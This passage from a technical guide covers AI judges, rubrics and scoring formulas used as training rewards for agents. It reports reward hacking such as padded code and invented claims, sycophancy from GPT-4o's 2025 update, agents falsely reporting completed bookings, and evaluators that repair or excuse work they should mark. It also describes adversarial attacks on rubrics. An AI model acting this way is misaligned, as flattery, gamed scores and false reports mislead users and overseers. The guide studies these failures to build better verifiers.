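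On 15,698 individual head-to-head comparisons, however, the judges agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. How to interpret that figure depends on how the team counted ties, but the agreement is much weaker than it was on rankings. Of the two judge models, the one that ranked the eight models better did worse on individual comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels many of a judge's errors, so a judge can rank models well even if it is poor at telling which of two pages is better. Training rewards individual attempts, so it relies on the judge's weaker ability, comparing individual pages.

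The "only two" claim is therefore too simple, but the three requirements are still useful for assessing a verifier. Whether a verifier meets them also depends on how hard the developer plans to optimise.

### Tests, overall scores and comparisons

A script can check the figures in the shop's report on returns in seconds and at almost no cost, but it can't check the explanation, because someone would have to know the right explanation already to write the test.

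Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes what an agent reports from the final state of the system. An agent can announce that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, so the test should look in the database. The guide also warns that such checks are brittle when a valid solution takes an unexpected form. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result, and it failed the test as written. (The airline might have sided with the test.)

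When a task has no correctness test, the simplest option is to ask an AI judge for one overall score. This takes a single model call and works for any kind of output. But without set weights for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, the judge may weigh them differently from one output to the next. If the score rises from six to eight, a developer also can't tell from it what improved.

Pairwise comparison, in which the judge says which of two pieces is better, avoids the need for a consistent scale but takes more calls to the judge. Scoring 16 reports separately takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the report shown first.

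Comparison also seems to make judges more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to make it more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, but in 9% when it scored them separately. In another experiment, both answers followed every formatting instruction the judge was supposed to check, so the right verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied in at least 85% of cases, depending on the model, while direct comparisons tied in at most 7%.

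*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave competing answers similar scores. The average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, respectively, with no significant difference overall. When forced to choose between the answers, the same models still picked a winner, but often picked a different one when asked again.

These were small or fairly old models, and newer judges may do better. A low flip rate also does not show that a judge's scores separate good work from bad, because a judge that gives almost everything the same score will rarely change its verdict. Scoring each piece separately still seems safer for training, because an agent trained on comparisons has many chances to learn that an assertive tone wins them. Comparison is more useful for choosing between a few finished pieces that differ in substance, provided the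 judge can declare a tie.

### What a rubric judge can inspect

A rubric replaces a single overall judgement with many narrower ones. Even with good criteria, the result depends on what evidence the judge can examine. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four rubric verifiers on agents' attempts at 24 tasks from junior investment banking, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet. Practising bankers had judged all 2,464 criteria. The team then repeated the comparison on 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar or sending messages.

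| Verifier | What it examines | Criteria misjudged, banking | Criteria misjudged, assistant tasks | Cost of judging the 24 assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The full trajectory, but not the files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Archipelago | A snapshot of changed files, converted to text | 10.3% | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $12.12 |
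| Gandalf | The agent's own working environment, with free choice of steps | 9.2% | 5.3% | $7.68 |

The snapshot worked nearly as well as full access for banking, where most of the evidence was in the files. It did much worse on the assistant tasks, where a criterion might concern whether the agent had sent a message, which left little trace in a snapshot. Reading the trajectory worked well on those tasks and was cheap. So a developer should work out where the evidence for each criterion would be before deciding how capable the judge needs to be. Gandalf had the lowest error rate in both settings, but Dücker and colleagues built it. They tested only one attempt per task and did not train an agent on its scores.

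None of the four was good at judging how a document looked. Even Gandalf misjudged 16% of the banking criteria about visual presentation.

Giving a judge access to the working environment is affordable, but the cost is not negligible. With one of Google's cheaper models, Gandalf judged all 24 banking tasks for $9.81, or about 41 cents each, while producing the work cost an average of 60 cents per task. At that rate, judging 100,000 training attempts would cost about $41,000. The cost depends mostly on how the judge handles the material. AutoRubric sends the whole trajectory again for each criterion, and with a more expensive model it cost $189 on a single banking task. Gandalf examines the files once and judges dozens of criteria in the same session.

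### A judge that operates the web page

Screenshots show a web page in one state, and source code does not reliably show what happens when someone submits a form or opens a menu. The Qwen Team found that when static judges relying on this evidence supplied the training reward, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code.

The team therefore built an *interactive judge*, which works in three stages:

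1. A planning model reads the task, the criteria and a description of the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key.
2. Ordinary software carries out the list in a live browser, recording the screen and any changes to the page after each step.
3. A judge model marks the page against the criteria, using frames from the recording together with the source code.

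The team used a planner for this job instead of a full agent, because an agent would cost more and its mistakes would compound. However, the planner cannot react when a click reveals something unexpected. Better planning also changes the scores. Giving the planner the evaluation checklist raised the ratings of two models' unchanged pages by about 15 points each, on a scale where the median model has 1,500.

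Reinforcement learning with the interactive judge led to higher test scores than with either static alternative, and code length stayed stable. The team attributes this to a reward based on what the page does, which is probably the main reason. But the judge still reads the source code, so padding might increase the reward in a longer run.

The team also used the interactive judge for *rejection sampling*, in which a model attempts each task several times, the judge selects the best attempt, and the developer trains the model on the selected attempts. With four attempts per task, the model's score rose from 78 to 84 on a human-graded benchmark and from 1,509 to 1,545 on QwenWebBench, an automated one.

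The human result is the more convincing of the two. Both benchmarks are internal, and according to the paper's appendix, the interactive judge itself rates pages on QwenWebBench, so some of the 36-point gain may only reflect the model learning to produce what that judge rates highly. When the team re-judged identical recordings of another model's pages five times, the ratings spanned 26 points.

### The user's reaction

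Users know better than any judge what they wanted, and they react to the work without being paid to, but they rarely rate it. The Qwen Team extracted user reactions from 125,528 trajectories in which senior software engineers at its company had used a coding assistant for everyday work. An AI judge read each conversation and labelled every user message as positive, negative or neutral towards what the assistant had just done. The judge had to quote the words that supported each label and choose neutral when in doubt.

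Users' reactions indicate much more about what went wrong than about what went well. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users mostly move on to the next request. The negative messages were also clearer, and the judge was highly confident about 82% of them, compared with 19% of the neutral ones. More than half of the complaints were about faulty execution, and about a fifth were about misunderstood requests.

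The team compared three ways of training on the labelled work. The simplest, *supervised fine-tuning*, teaches the model to imitate everything the assistant wrote and ignores the labels. The second gives more weight to work that users liked (1.2) and less to work they disliked (0.8). This helped a little, but the results were sensitive to the weight on disliked work. Average performance on three coding benchmarks was 41.8% with equal weights and 44.4% with a weight of 0.8 on disliked work. It fell to 35.1% with a weight of 0.5, and was 37.2% when the team discarded disliked work. Rejected work evidently still contains much worth imitating, such as sensible commands on the way to a wrong result.

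The third method, *Span-KTO*, also pushes the model away from what users rejected. It divides each trajectory into spans, where a span is everything the assistant did in response to one user message. For each span, let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was, and let z be a running average of r over recent spans. Training then tries to increase

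- σ(β(r − z)) for a span that the user liked
- σ(−β(r − z)) for a span that the user disliked

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The team's best setting for β was 0.01. A liked span with r equal to the average then scores 0.5, one with r 100 above it scores 0.73, and one with r 500 above it scores 0.99. Further gains are tiny after that, so no single span can pull the model very far. The model simply imitates the neutral spans.

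Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, it solved 59.8% of problems, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. On an internal benchmark of the same kind, it raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. Most of these results came from tests rather than users' judgments, so the model cannot have gained merely by learning to please people. The comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, which inflates all the scores somewhat, and it doesn't measure whether users were happier with the new model.

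The team avoided training a reward model on the reactions because a policy would learn to exploit it. The training data comes from past conversations, so the policy also can't adapt to the judge that labelled them. But an AI judge still interprets the users' reactions, and its misreadings go into the training data.

Users can also approve of bad work. In one labelling example, an assistant wrote a function that would call itself forever, and the user glanced at its first line and said it looked fine. The AI judge had to label such a reaction positive but unreasonable, so that nobody would use the code as a good example. This works only when the judge notices a fault that the user missed. The judge rated 98.9% of users' evaluations as reasonable, which may mean that engineers judge code well or that the judge missed the same faults.

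### When users liked the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

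The checks before release did not stop it. The new model did well on automated evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April. After seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI changed its instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

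The user trial and the new reward both relied largely on how people reacted soon after reading an answer, so the trial was a less independent check than it seemed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it has not isolated how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The case still shows that a second verifier adds little if it misses the same problems as the first.

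### An agent that inspects a long project

Some agents build whole software projects from a written specification. Covering one project might take hundreds of tests, and tests written in advance would miss the unusual cases specific to each design. The Qwen Team used another agent to evaluate the projects. It turns the specification into a checklist, examines and runs the code, and reports the share of items that pass and an overall score.

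The team checked the evaluator on 104 projects that already had tests. Several models had attempted each project, and the team kept up to four attempts per project with widely different test results. It then measured how often the evaluator picked the attempt that did best on the tests. With four attempts, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

The evaluator performed badly under its first instructions because it often read the code without running it. Once the team told it to run tests, it picked the best attempt 57.9% of the time. It still tended to test small functions and miss that the whole program would not start. It also read files it did not need, and sometimes repaired the code before marking it or excused failures. Three more rounds of instructions dealt with these faults, and accuracy rose to 67.4%. A further round added long lists of forbidden commands and extra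 procedure, and accuracy fell to 59.6%.

Accuracy overstates this progress. The team also measured *regret*, the gap in test score between the best attempt and the one the evaluator chose. On a scale from 0 to 1, average regret was 0.086 with the first of these sets of instructions and 0.089 with the most accurate set. With the most accurate set, the evaluator chose the best attempt more often, but its wrong choices scored further below the best. A stronger model helped more. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 70.4% of the time and had an average regret of 0.052.

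According to the paper, the overall score tracks test results much better than the share of checklist items passed. Its figures support this for the later versions of the instructions, but the checklist tracked test results better for the first three. Developers should compare the two on their own tasks.

The real test of an evaluator is whether training on the attempts it selects produces a better model. The team fine-tuned a smaller model on different selections from 19,050 attempts. The model had scored 11.4 before training.

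| Training data | Number of attempts | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Selection by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| Everything | 19,050 | 24.8 |

With the same amount of data, training on the evaluator's selection scored 1.9 points higher than training on a random selection. Training on all the data scored higher still but took longer. The 1.9-point gain is uncertain, because the model trained on all the data scored 23.1, 21.2 and 24.8 at successive checkpoints. The evidence that an agent can usefully judge long projects is encouraging but limited. Filtering makes most sense when training is expensive and only a small share of the attempts are good.

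### Experts and delayed results

Experts are the usual standard for judging other verifiers, but they also disagree with one another. In Dücker and colleagues' banking study, two bankers working independently gave the same verdict on 92.1% of criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The criteria were narrow yes-or-no questions about finished files, and agreement is much lower on broader judgements.

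People also miss things in long records. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether agents had completed web tasks, then showed them an AI verifier's verdict and reasoning. The reviewers changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier had flagged a fault. A tired reviewer can easily overlook one wrong screen among fifty, though some of these reviewers may simply have deferred to the verifier.

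The main problem with experts is their limited time. At ten minutes each, 100,000 training attempts would take about 16,700 hours to review, or more than eight years of full-time work. Experts are more useful for reviewing a sample to check a faster verifier, or for judging the last few candidates. For the shop, an AI judge could narrow 16 reports to two, and an analyst could then spend an hour on each.

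Real-world results are slower still, but they can settle questions that no reader of a report can. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks the ways of checking a claim. Formal proof comes first, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgement near the bottom and a model's own opinion last. The survey found no system based on a language model with an externally validated check built into its research loop.

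Physical results still need interpretation. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that was reported to have made dozens of new materials. Other scientists later questioned whether the materials had been identified correctly.

The shop could get much better evidence from an experiment than from next quarter's overall return rate. It could charge a random half of its customers for returns and keep returns free for the rest. Apart from boots, it sells 8,000 items a quarter, so each group would buy about 4,000. If free returns raise the return rate from 7.5% to 9.5%, the expected difference is about three times its standard error, so one quarter would probably be enough to detect it. For boots, with only 1,000 pairs in each group, a difference of two percentage points would be about the same size as its standard error. The experiment could therefore show the general effect of free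 returns, but not how much of the rise in boot returns was the supplier's fault. Finding out whether the charge drove regular customers away would take much longer.

A result that arrives after three months is too late to reward the agent that wrote the report, but it can still show which of the faster verifiers favoured the right report and how much to trust each of them next time.

### Scoring the result or the steps

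A verifier can judge what the agent achieved, how it went about it, or both. Rosset and colleagues, who work on agents that operate websites, recommend scoring the two separately. The *outcome* score is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The *process* score is the number of points the agent earned for its steps, divided by the number available. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password gets a full process score but fails on outcome. One that buys the product but adds an unwanted warranty fails on outcome and also loses some process points.

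Process and outcome scores can differ widely. When a GPT-5 agent attempted 597 web tasks, a verifier judged its process successful in 63.5% of cases and its outcome successful in 39.9%. A developer who looked only at the process score would greatly overestimate how often users got what they wanted, while rewarding only outcomes would penalise the agent for failures it couldn't prevent, such as a product being out of stock.

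Process is also harder to judge consistently. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The people judging these web tasks reached 0.53–0.57 for outcomes and 0.36–0.45 for process. The bankers, who had narrower questions, reached 0.82.

That is a good reason to make the outcome the main reward wherever someone can observe it. If developers reward particular steps, an agent that finds a better method than the one they had in mind also gets less reward. But developers have to look at the steps when a result can be right for the wrong reasons, as with the coding model that fetched published fixes, or when the agent might do damage along the way. Then it is safer to penalise specific forbidden actions than to reward the agent for looking diligent.

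Judging intermediate steps is also useful when waiting for final results takes a lot of compute. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents partway through their tasks and had an AI judge score the unfinished work against a rubric for each task. Agents trained on these scores solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on complete attempts and real test results. Training on the judge's scores also used 52.7% fewer tokens.

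Yet when two attempts had different final results, the early scores favoured the better one only about 60–65% of the time. A signal that is wrong in more than a third of comparisons can apparently still train an agent, probably because many of its errors cancel over thousands of attempts. The saving depends on having some final results, however, because Yao and colleagues built the rubrics from earlier attempts whose test results they knew. Someone without any final results could not have built the rubrics the same way, and could not tell if the early scores stopped predicting success.

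Most open-ended tasks have several of the features below and need more than one verifier.

| Feature of the task | Suitable verifier | Main thing to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the work has a definite answer | Tests for that part, and another verifier for the rest | The agent neglects whatever the tests leave out |
| A few finished pieces compete and nobody will train on the verdicts | Pairwise comparison in both orders, with ties allowed | Confident style beats substance |
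| The product is a document or a set of files | A rubric judge that can open the files and check the sources | Weak judgement of appearance and of links between files |
| The product responds to use, or the agent changes something outside its files | An interactive judge, or a check of the system's final state | The judge never tries the feature that is broken |
| Users find out quickly whether the work succeeds | Users' reactions, especially their complaints | Users reward work that pleases them before its faults appear |
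| The project is long and its specification is loose | An evaluating agent that runs the product | The evaluator repairs or excuses the work it should mark |
| Faults are costly and hard to see | Experts on a sample and on the final candidates | Fatigue and disagreement between experts |
| The result arrives months later | A rubric judge now, checked against an experiment later | Other changes in the meantime obscure the result |
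| The method matters, or outside obstacles often decide the result | Separate scores for outcome and process | Marks for effort hide the lack of results |

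## Writing a rubric and turning it into a score

An AI judge that marks work against a rubric can reward only what the rubric describes. Whoever writes the rubric has to choose the criteria, word them so a judge can check them, weight them, and decide how to combine the marks into one score. A mistake at any of these steps can make a worse report score higher than a better one, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

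### Choosing and wording the criteria

The criteria should come from the target, including the parts nobody stated. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates explicit requirements, which appear in the prompt, from implicit ones, which a well-informed person would expect anyway. The shop's owner never asked the agent to check whether free returns could explain the rise, but anyone who understood the data would expect that check. In its tests of three commercial research agents, implicit requirements and the synthesis of information together accounted for 45–50% of failures. One way to find implicit requirements is to imagine a report that meets every criterion on the list but would still disappoint the owner.

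Each criterion should contain one requirement. "Identifies the cause and supports it with figures" contains two, and a judge may give credit when a response meets only one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and three stronger judges all rejected it. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some.

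Splitting a criterion can distort the weights, though. If a writer splits a criterion with a weight of 3 into three criteria and gives each a weight of 3, that aspect of the work counts three times as much as before. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce AI research papers, avoids this by arranging criteria in a tree. If a branch is worth a fifth of the total, a criterion worth half of that branch counts for a tenth, however many criteria the other branches contain. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) presents an automatic alternative that splits broad criteria, removes redundant ones and adjusts the weights so that closely correlated criteria don't dominate.

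The wording should also make clear what counts as evidence. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a medical criterion that a response "considers the patient's location". A response can earn credit for this by remarking that guidelines differ between regions, whereas "asks for the patient's location" requires an action that the judge can look for. Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and had another model delete whatever the criterion required. When judging the edited responses, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Better wording can't prevent all of these errors, because the judges sometimes gave credit with no basis in the response.

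Starace and colleagues choose which files to give the judge based on the type of criterion. For a criterion about whether the agent reproduced a result, they give the judge the output of a fresh run of the agent's code, but not the source code. For a criterion about whether the agent wrote the right code, they give it the source code but not the output.

A rubric that only lists things to include doesn't penalise invented claims, so it also needs negative criteria. Most rubrics put little weight on these, and judges often apply them badly. In a test by *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric judging, a judge recognised 70% of cases of brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model with positive criteria only and another with penalties as well. The model without penalties scored higher on a medical benchmark (66.2 against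 63.2), which the researchers attribute to the judge's errors on negative criteria. Such errors are a reason to word negative criteria narrowly and check how well the judge applies them, but dropping the criteria is risky when a false claim could do real damage.

Finally, the writer must decide whether a judge can give partial credit. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between AI judges and people using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The best judge scored 0.72–0.76 when it could only mark a criterion as met or not met, and 0.56–0.57 when it could also choose "partially satisfied". Three options leave more room for disagreement than two, so part of the drop would occur with any judge. *Autorubric* recommends yes-or-no marks where there is a defensible threshold and graded marks where the differences between levels are meaningful. On its graded criteria, a judge gave exactly the right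 mark 38–58% of the time and was within one step 85–93% of the time.

### The scoring formula

Suppose the shop's rubric has six positive criteria and one negative criterion. A short report blames the new boot supplier, gives the figures and recommends a sensible remedy, but doesn't discuss other causes or the limits of the data. A padded report covers all six positive criteria, but also states that most customers who returned boots complained about the fit. The database doesn't record why customers return things, so the agent made this up.

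| Criterion | Weight | Short report | Padded report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the new supplier as the main cause of the rise in boot returns | 5 | Met | Met |
| States the size of the effect (boot returns rose from 200 to 440) | 4 | Met | Met |
| Gives evidence from the database that the rise is concentrated in boots | 3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions alternative causes | 3 | Not met | Met |
| States the limitations of the data | 2 | Not met | Met |
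| Makes a recommendation that follows from the cause | 3 | Met | Met |
| Makes a claim that the data does not support | −4 | Avoided | Present |

The standard formula, as Mahmoud and colleagues give it, adds the weights of the positive criteria that the work meets to the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, then divides by the total absolute weight:

score = (positive weights met + negative weights avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

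The absolute weights total 20 + 4 = 24. The short report earns 15 for positive criteria and 4 for avoiding the unsupported claim, so it scores 19/24, or 0.79. The padded report earns 20 for positive criteria and nothing for the negative one, so it scores 20/24, or 0.83. It scores higher even though an owner who believed it might pay for an unnecessary new size guide.

Under this formula, a blank page scores 4/24 because it contains no unsupported claims. Sharma and colleagues instead subtract penalties from the positive weight a report earns, then divide by the total positive weight. The blank page then scores zero, the short report 15/20 and the padded report 16/20. For any one rubric, this variant ranks reports in the same order as the standard formula, so the short report still ranks below the padded one. But it makes scores easier to compare between tasks whose rubrics have different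 amounts of negative weight.

### Stopping a false claim from paying

The padded report gains 5 points by covering alternatives and limitations, and loses 4 for the false claim. If the penalty is p, the short report scores (15 + p)/(20 + p) and the padded one scores 20/(20 + p). They tie at p = 5, and the short report wins with any larger penalty. At p = 6, for example, the scores are 21/26 and 20/26. This threshold depends on the rest of the rubric. If the writer adds two more criteria worth 3 points each that only the padded report meets, the penalty has to exceed 11 for the short report to win.

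Better wording can also reverse the order. Suppose the criterion on alternatives requires the report to test another cause, for instance by comparing the return rate on other goods before and after returns became free. The padded report only lists free returns as a possibility, so it would lose the 3 points and fall to 17/24, behind the short report's 19/24, with the penalty still at its original 4.

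The strictest option is a *veto*, under which one serious fault sets the whole score to zero. *CARE* (2026), a method for developing rubrics, multiplies the ordinary score by 1 for each hard constraint the response satisfies and by 0 for each one it violates. With a veto on unsupported claims, the padded report scores 0 whatever else the rubric contains, and the short one still scores 19/24.

A veto lowers scores more when the judge wrongly finds a fault. Suppose the judge wrongly finds an unsupported claim in one in ten reports like the short one. Their average score drops from 19/24 to 18.6/24 under the weighted sum, but to 17.1/24 under the veto. A veto also doesn't help when the judge misses a false claim, because the padded report then scores 24/24 under either method. If every attempt at a task triggers the veto, they all score zero and provide no training signal. So vetoes suit faults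 that are serious, fairly rare and easy to recognise.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar rule to omissions. The content score counts only if the response fails no essential criterion and partly meets at most one. This prevents minor merits from making up for a major failure, but the rubric's writer has to use the label "essential" sparingly. If discussing alternative causes were labelled essential, the short report would score zero too.

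A less drastic option is to group criteria and give credit for a group only when the work meets every criterion in it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes this under the name ProRubric. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit. For the shop, one group might cover the diagnosis (cause, size, evidence and no unsupported claims, worth 16 points), another the alternatives and limitations (5), and a third the recommendation (3). The short report earns 16 + 3 = 19 out of 24, and the padded report earns 5 + 3 = 8.

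The result depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the ban on unsupported claims were grouped with alternatives and limitations instead, both reports would fail that group and score 15/24. The rubric's writer still has to decide which faults should cancel which merits, just as they would when choosing weights.

### Rubrics as Rewards

A developer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark instead of using a formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) compared this with a weighted sum by training models on each kind of score.

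Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, basing each rubric on a reference answer. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The models' instructions called for criteria that reflected expert knowledge, covered several aspects of quality, differed in importance and made sense without further context. The model that wrote each rubric also labelled its criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls.

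The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The reward came from one of five methods:

- **Explicit:** the judge marked each criterion separately, and a formula combined the marks with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls.
- **Implicit:** the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one mark from 1 to 10.
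- **Predefined:** the judge used the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as whether the response was concise.
- **Direct:** the judge gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
- **Reference:** the judge compared the response with the reference answer and gave a mark from 1 to 10.

The implicit method did best overall. Compared with direct marking, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Its advantage over reference marking was much smaller. The predefined criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because they missed what each question specifically required.

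The HealthBench result is weaker evidence than the result on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

Another experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer, using about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

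| Basis for the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Someone who already has good reference answers should therefore expect a smaller benefit from rubrics than the headline figures. Open-ended work such as the shop's report usually has no reference answer, so the rubric has to be written without one.

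In another comparison, the weights mattered surprisingly little. Rubrics with all their labels led to a score of 37.2%, and the same rubrics without importance labels led to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, while keeping only the essential criteria reduced it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that generated pitfalls are too vague to catch the errors a model makes. Small differences in an average score don't show that weights are unimportant in a case like the shop's, where a single point decides the winner.

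A rubric can easily give the wrong sign to the weight of a pitfall, a criterion about a mistake to avoid. One of the example rubrics gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that an answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. A program that deducts a point when this criterion is met would penalise a correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by wording pitfalls positively and giving them positive weights.

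### Expert and generated rubrics

Experts produced several of the best-known rubric sets, at considerable expense.

| Rubric set | Who wrote it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | About 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations |
| ResearchRubrics | People with strong science or engineering backgrounds | 2,593 criteria for 101 research prompts |
| PaperBench | OpenAI researchers, each time with an author of the paper | 8,316 criteria for 20 papers |
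| RubricHub | AI models | About 110,000 rubrics, with over 30 criteria each on average in medicine and writing |

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench. For ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent check. The whole benchmark took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt. A PaperBench rubric took several weeks, partly because Starace and colleagues kept dividing each requirement until an expert could check it in under 15 minutes.

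This is practical for a benchmark but not for training on 100,000 prompts. Li and colleagues generated the RubricHub rubrics in three stages. First, a model drafts criteria from the prompt and a sample response, following a list of principles for good rubrics. The sample keeps the criteria from becoming generic. Several models produce drafts this way, and the second stage merges them and removes duplicates. Finally, a model compares two excellent responses and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional, so that strong models still have something to improve.

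Models trained on simple generated rubrics scored 60.9 on HealthBench, and the score rose to 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2 as Li and colleagues added each stage. They also rewrote the rubrics for the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Training on the same questions with the new rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1, a much larger effect than any change of weights in Gunjal and colleagues' tests.

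Having a language model reword a good rubric can also make it worse. Adding short examples to the ResearchRubrics criteria increased agreement between AI judges and people by one to three points, but when Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and reword the criteria, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They attribute the fall to changes in meaning and emphasis. The people probably marked against the original wording, in which case some of the fall arose because they and the AI judges were using different criteria, not because the new criteria were worse. The result is still a reason to be wary of letting a model reword criteria that an expert has approved.

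In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, physicians' rubrics did no better than generated ones, but the generated rubrics drew on reference answers. Experts seem most valuable for supplying such answers and deciding what matters most. A model can then write much of the rubric.

### Repairing a rubric before training

A developer can look for weaknesses in a rubric before training an agent on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an inexpensive way to do this, which is to edit existing answers and record how the score changes. On 300 clinical cases scored with a weighted sum, naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An agent trained on this score would therefore gain by naming extra items and lose little by omitting important advice.

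Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, go further and repair the faults they find. Their system, RubricArmor, starts from a generated rubric and repeats the following steps:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect, and describes the defect.
2. A judge marks the answer against the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
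3. Another judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repairing model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
5. The rubric judge marks the answer again. The answer must now fail at least one criterion.
6. A reviewing model checks that the change is justified, preserves the valid criteria and doesn't exclude other good answers.

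The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In the shop example, an attack might attribute all 240 extra boot returns to the supplier and add that free returns "may also have played a part". That remark satisfies a criterion that only requires the report to mention alternatives. A repair could require the report to estimate the effect of free returns from the rise in the return rate on other goods. The review matters here because a report could reasonably make the estimate another way.

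Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. On average, unrepaired rubrics favoured the better answer 70.11% of the time, the best competing method 73.97%, and RubricArmor 77.09%. Accuracy was lower, at 71.69%, when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an answer, and 72.80% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects.

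The team also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though some margins were small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, RubricArmor's win rate after correcting for length was 42.43% with Qwen3-4B, against 42.15% for the next best method, and 24.34% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against 22.84%.

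The repairs need several model calls per round, and an error by the quality judge can introduce a bad criterion. The tasks were chat queries, for which an attacker can write a complete answer in a single step. To attack a rubric for long agent work, the attacker would have to produce a plausible set of files or a trajectory, which takes much longer. ImpossibleRubrics, a separate benchmark, tests generated rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks, and other methods revise rubrics during training.

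### Whether finer criteria help

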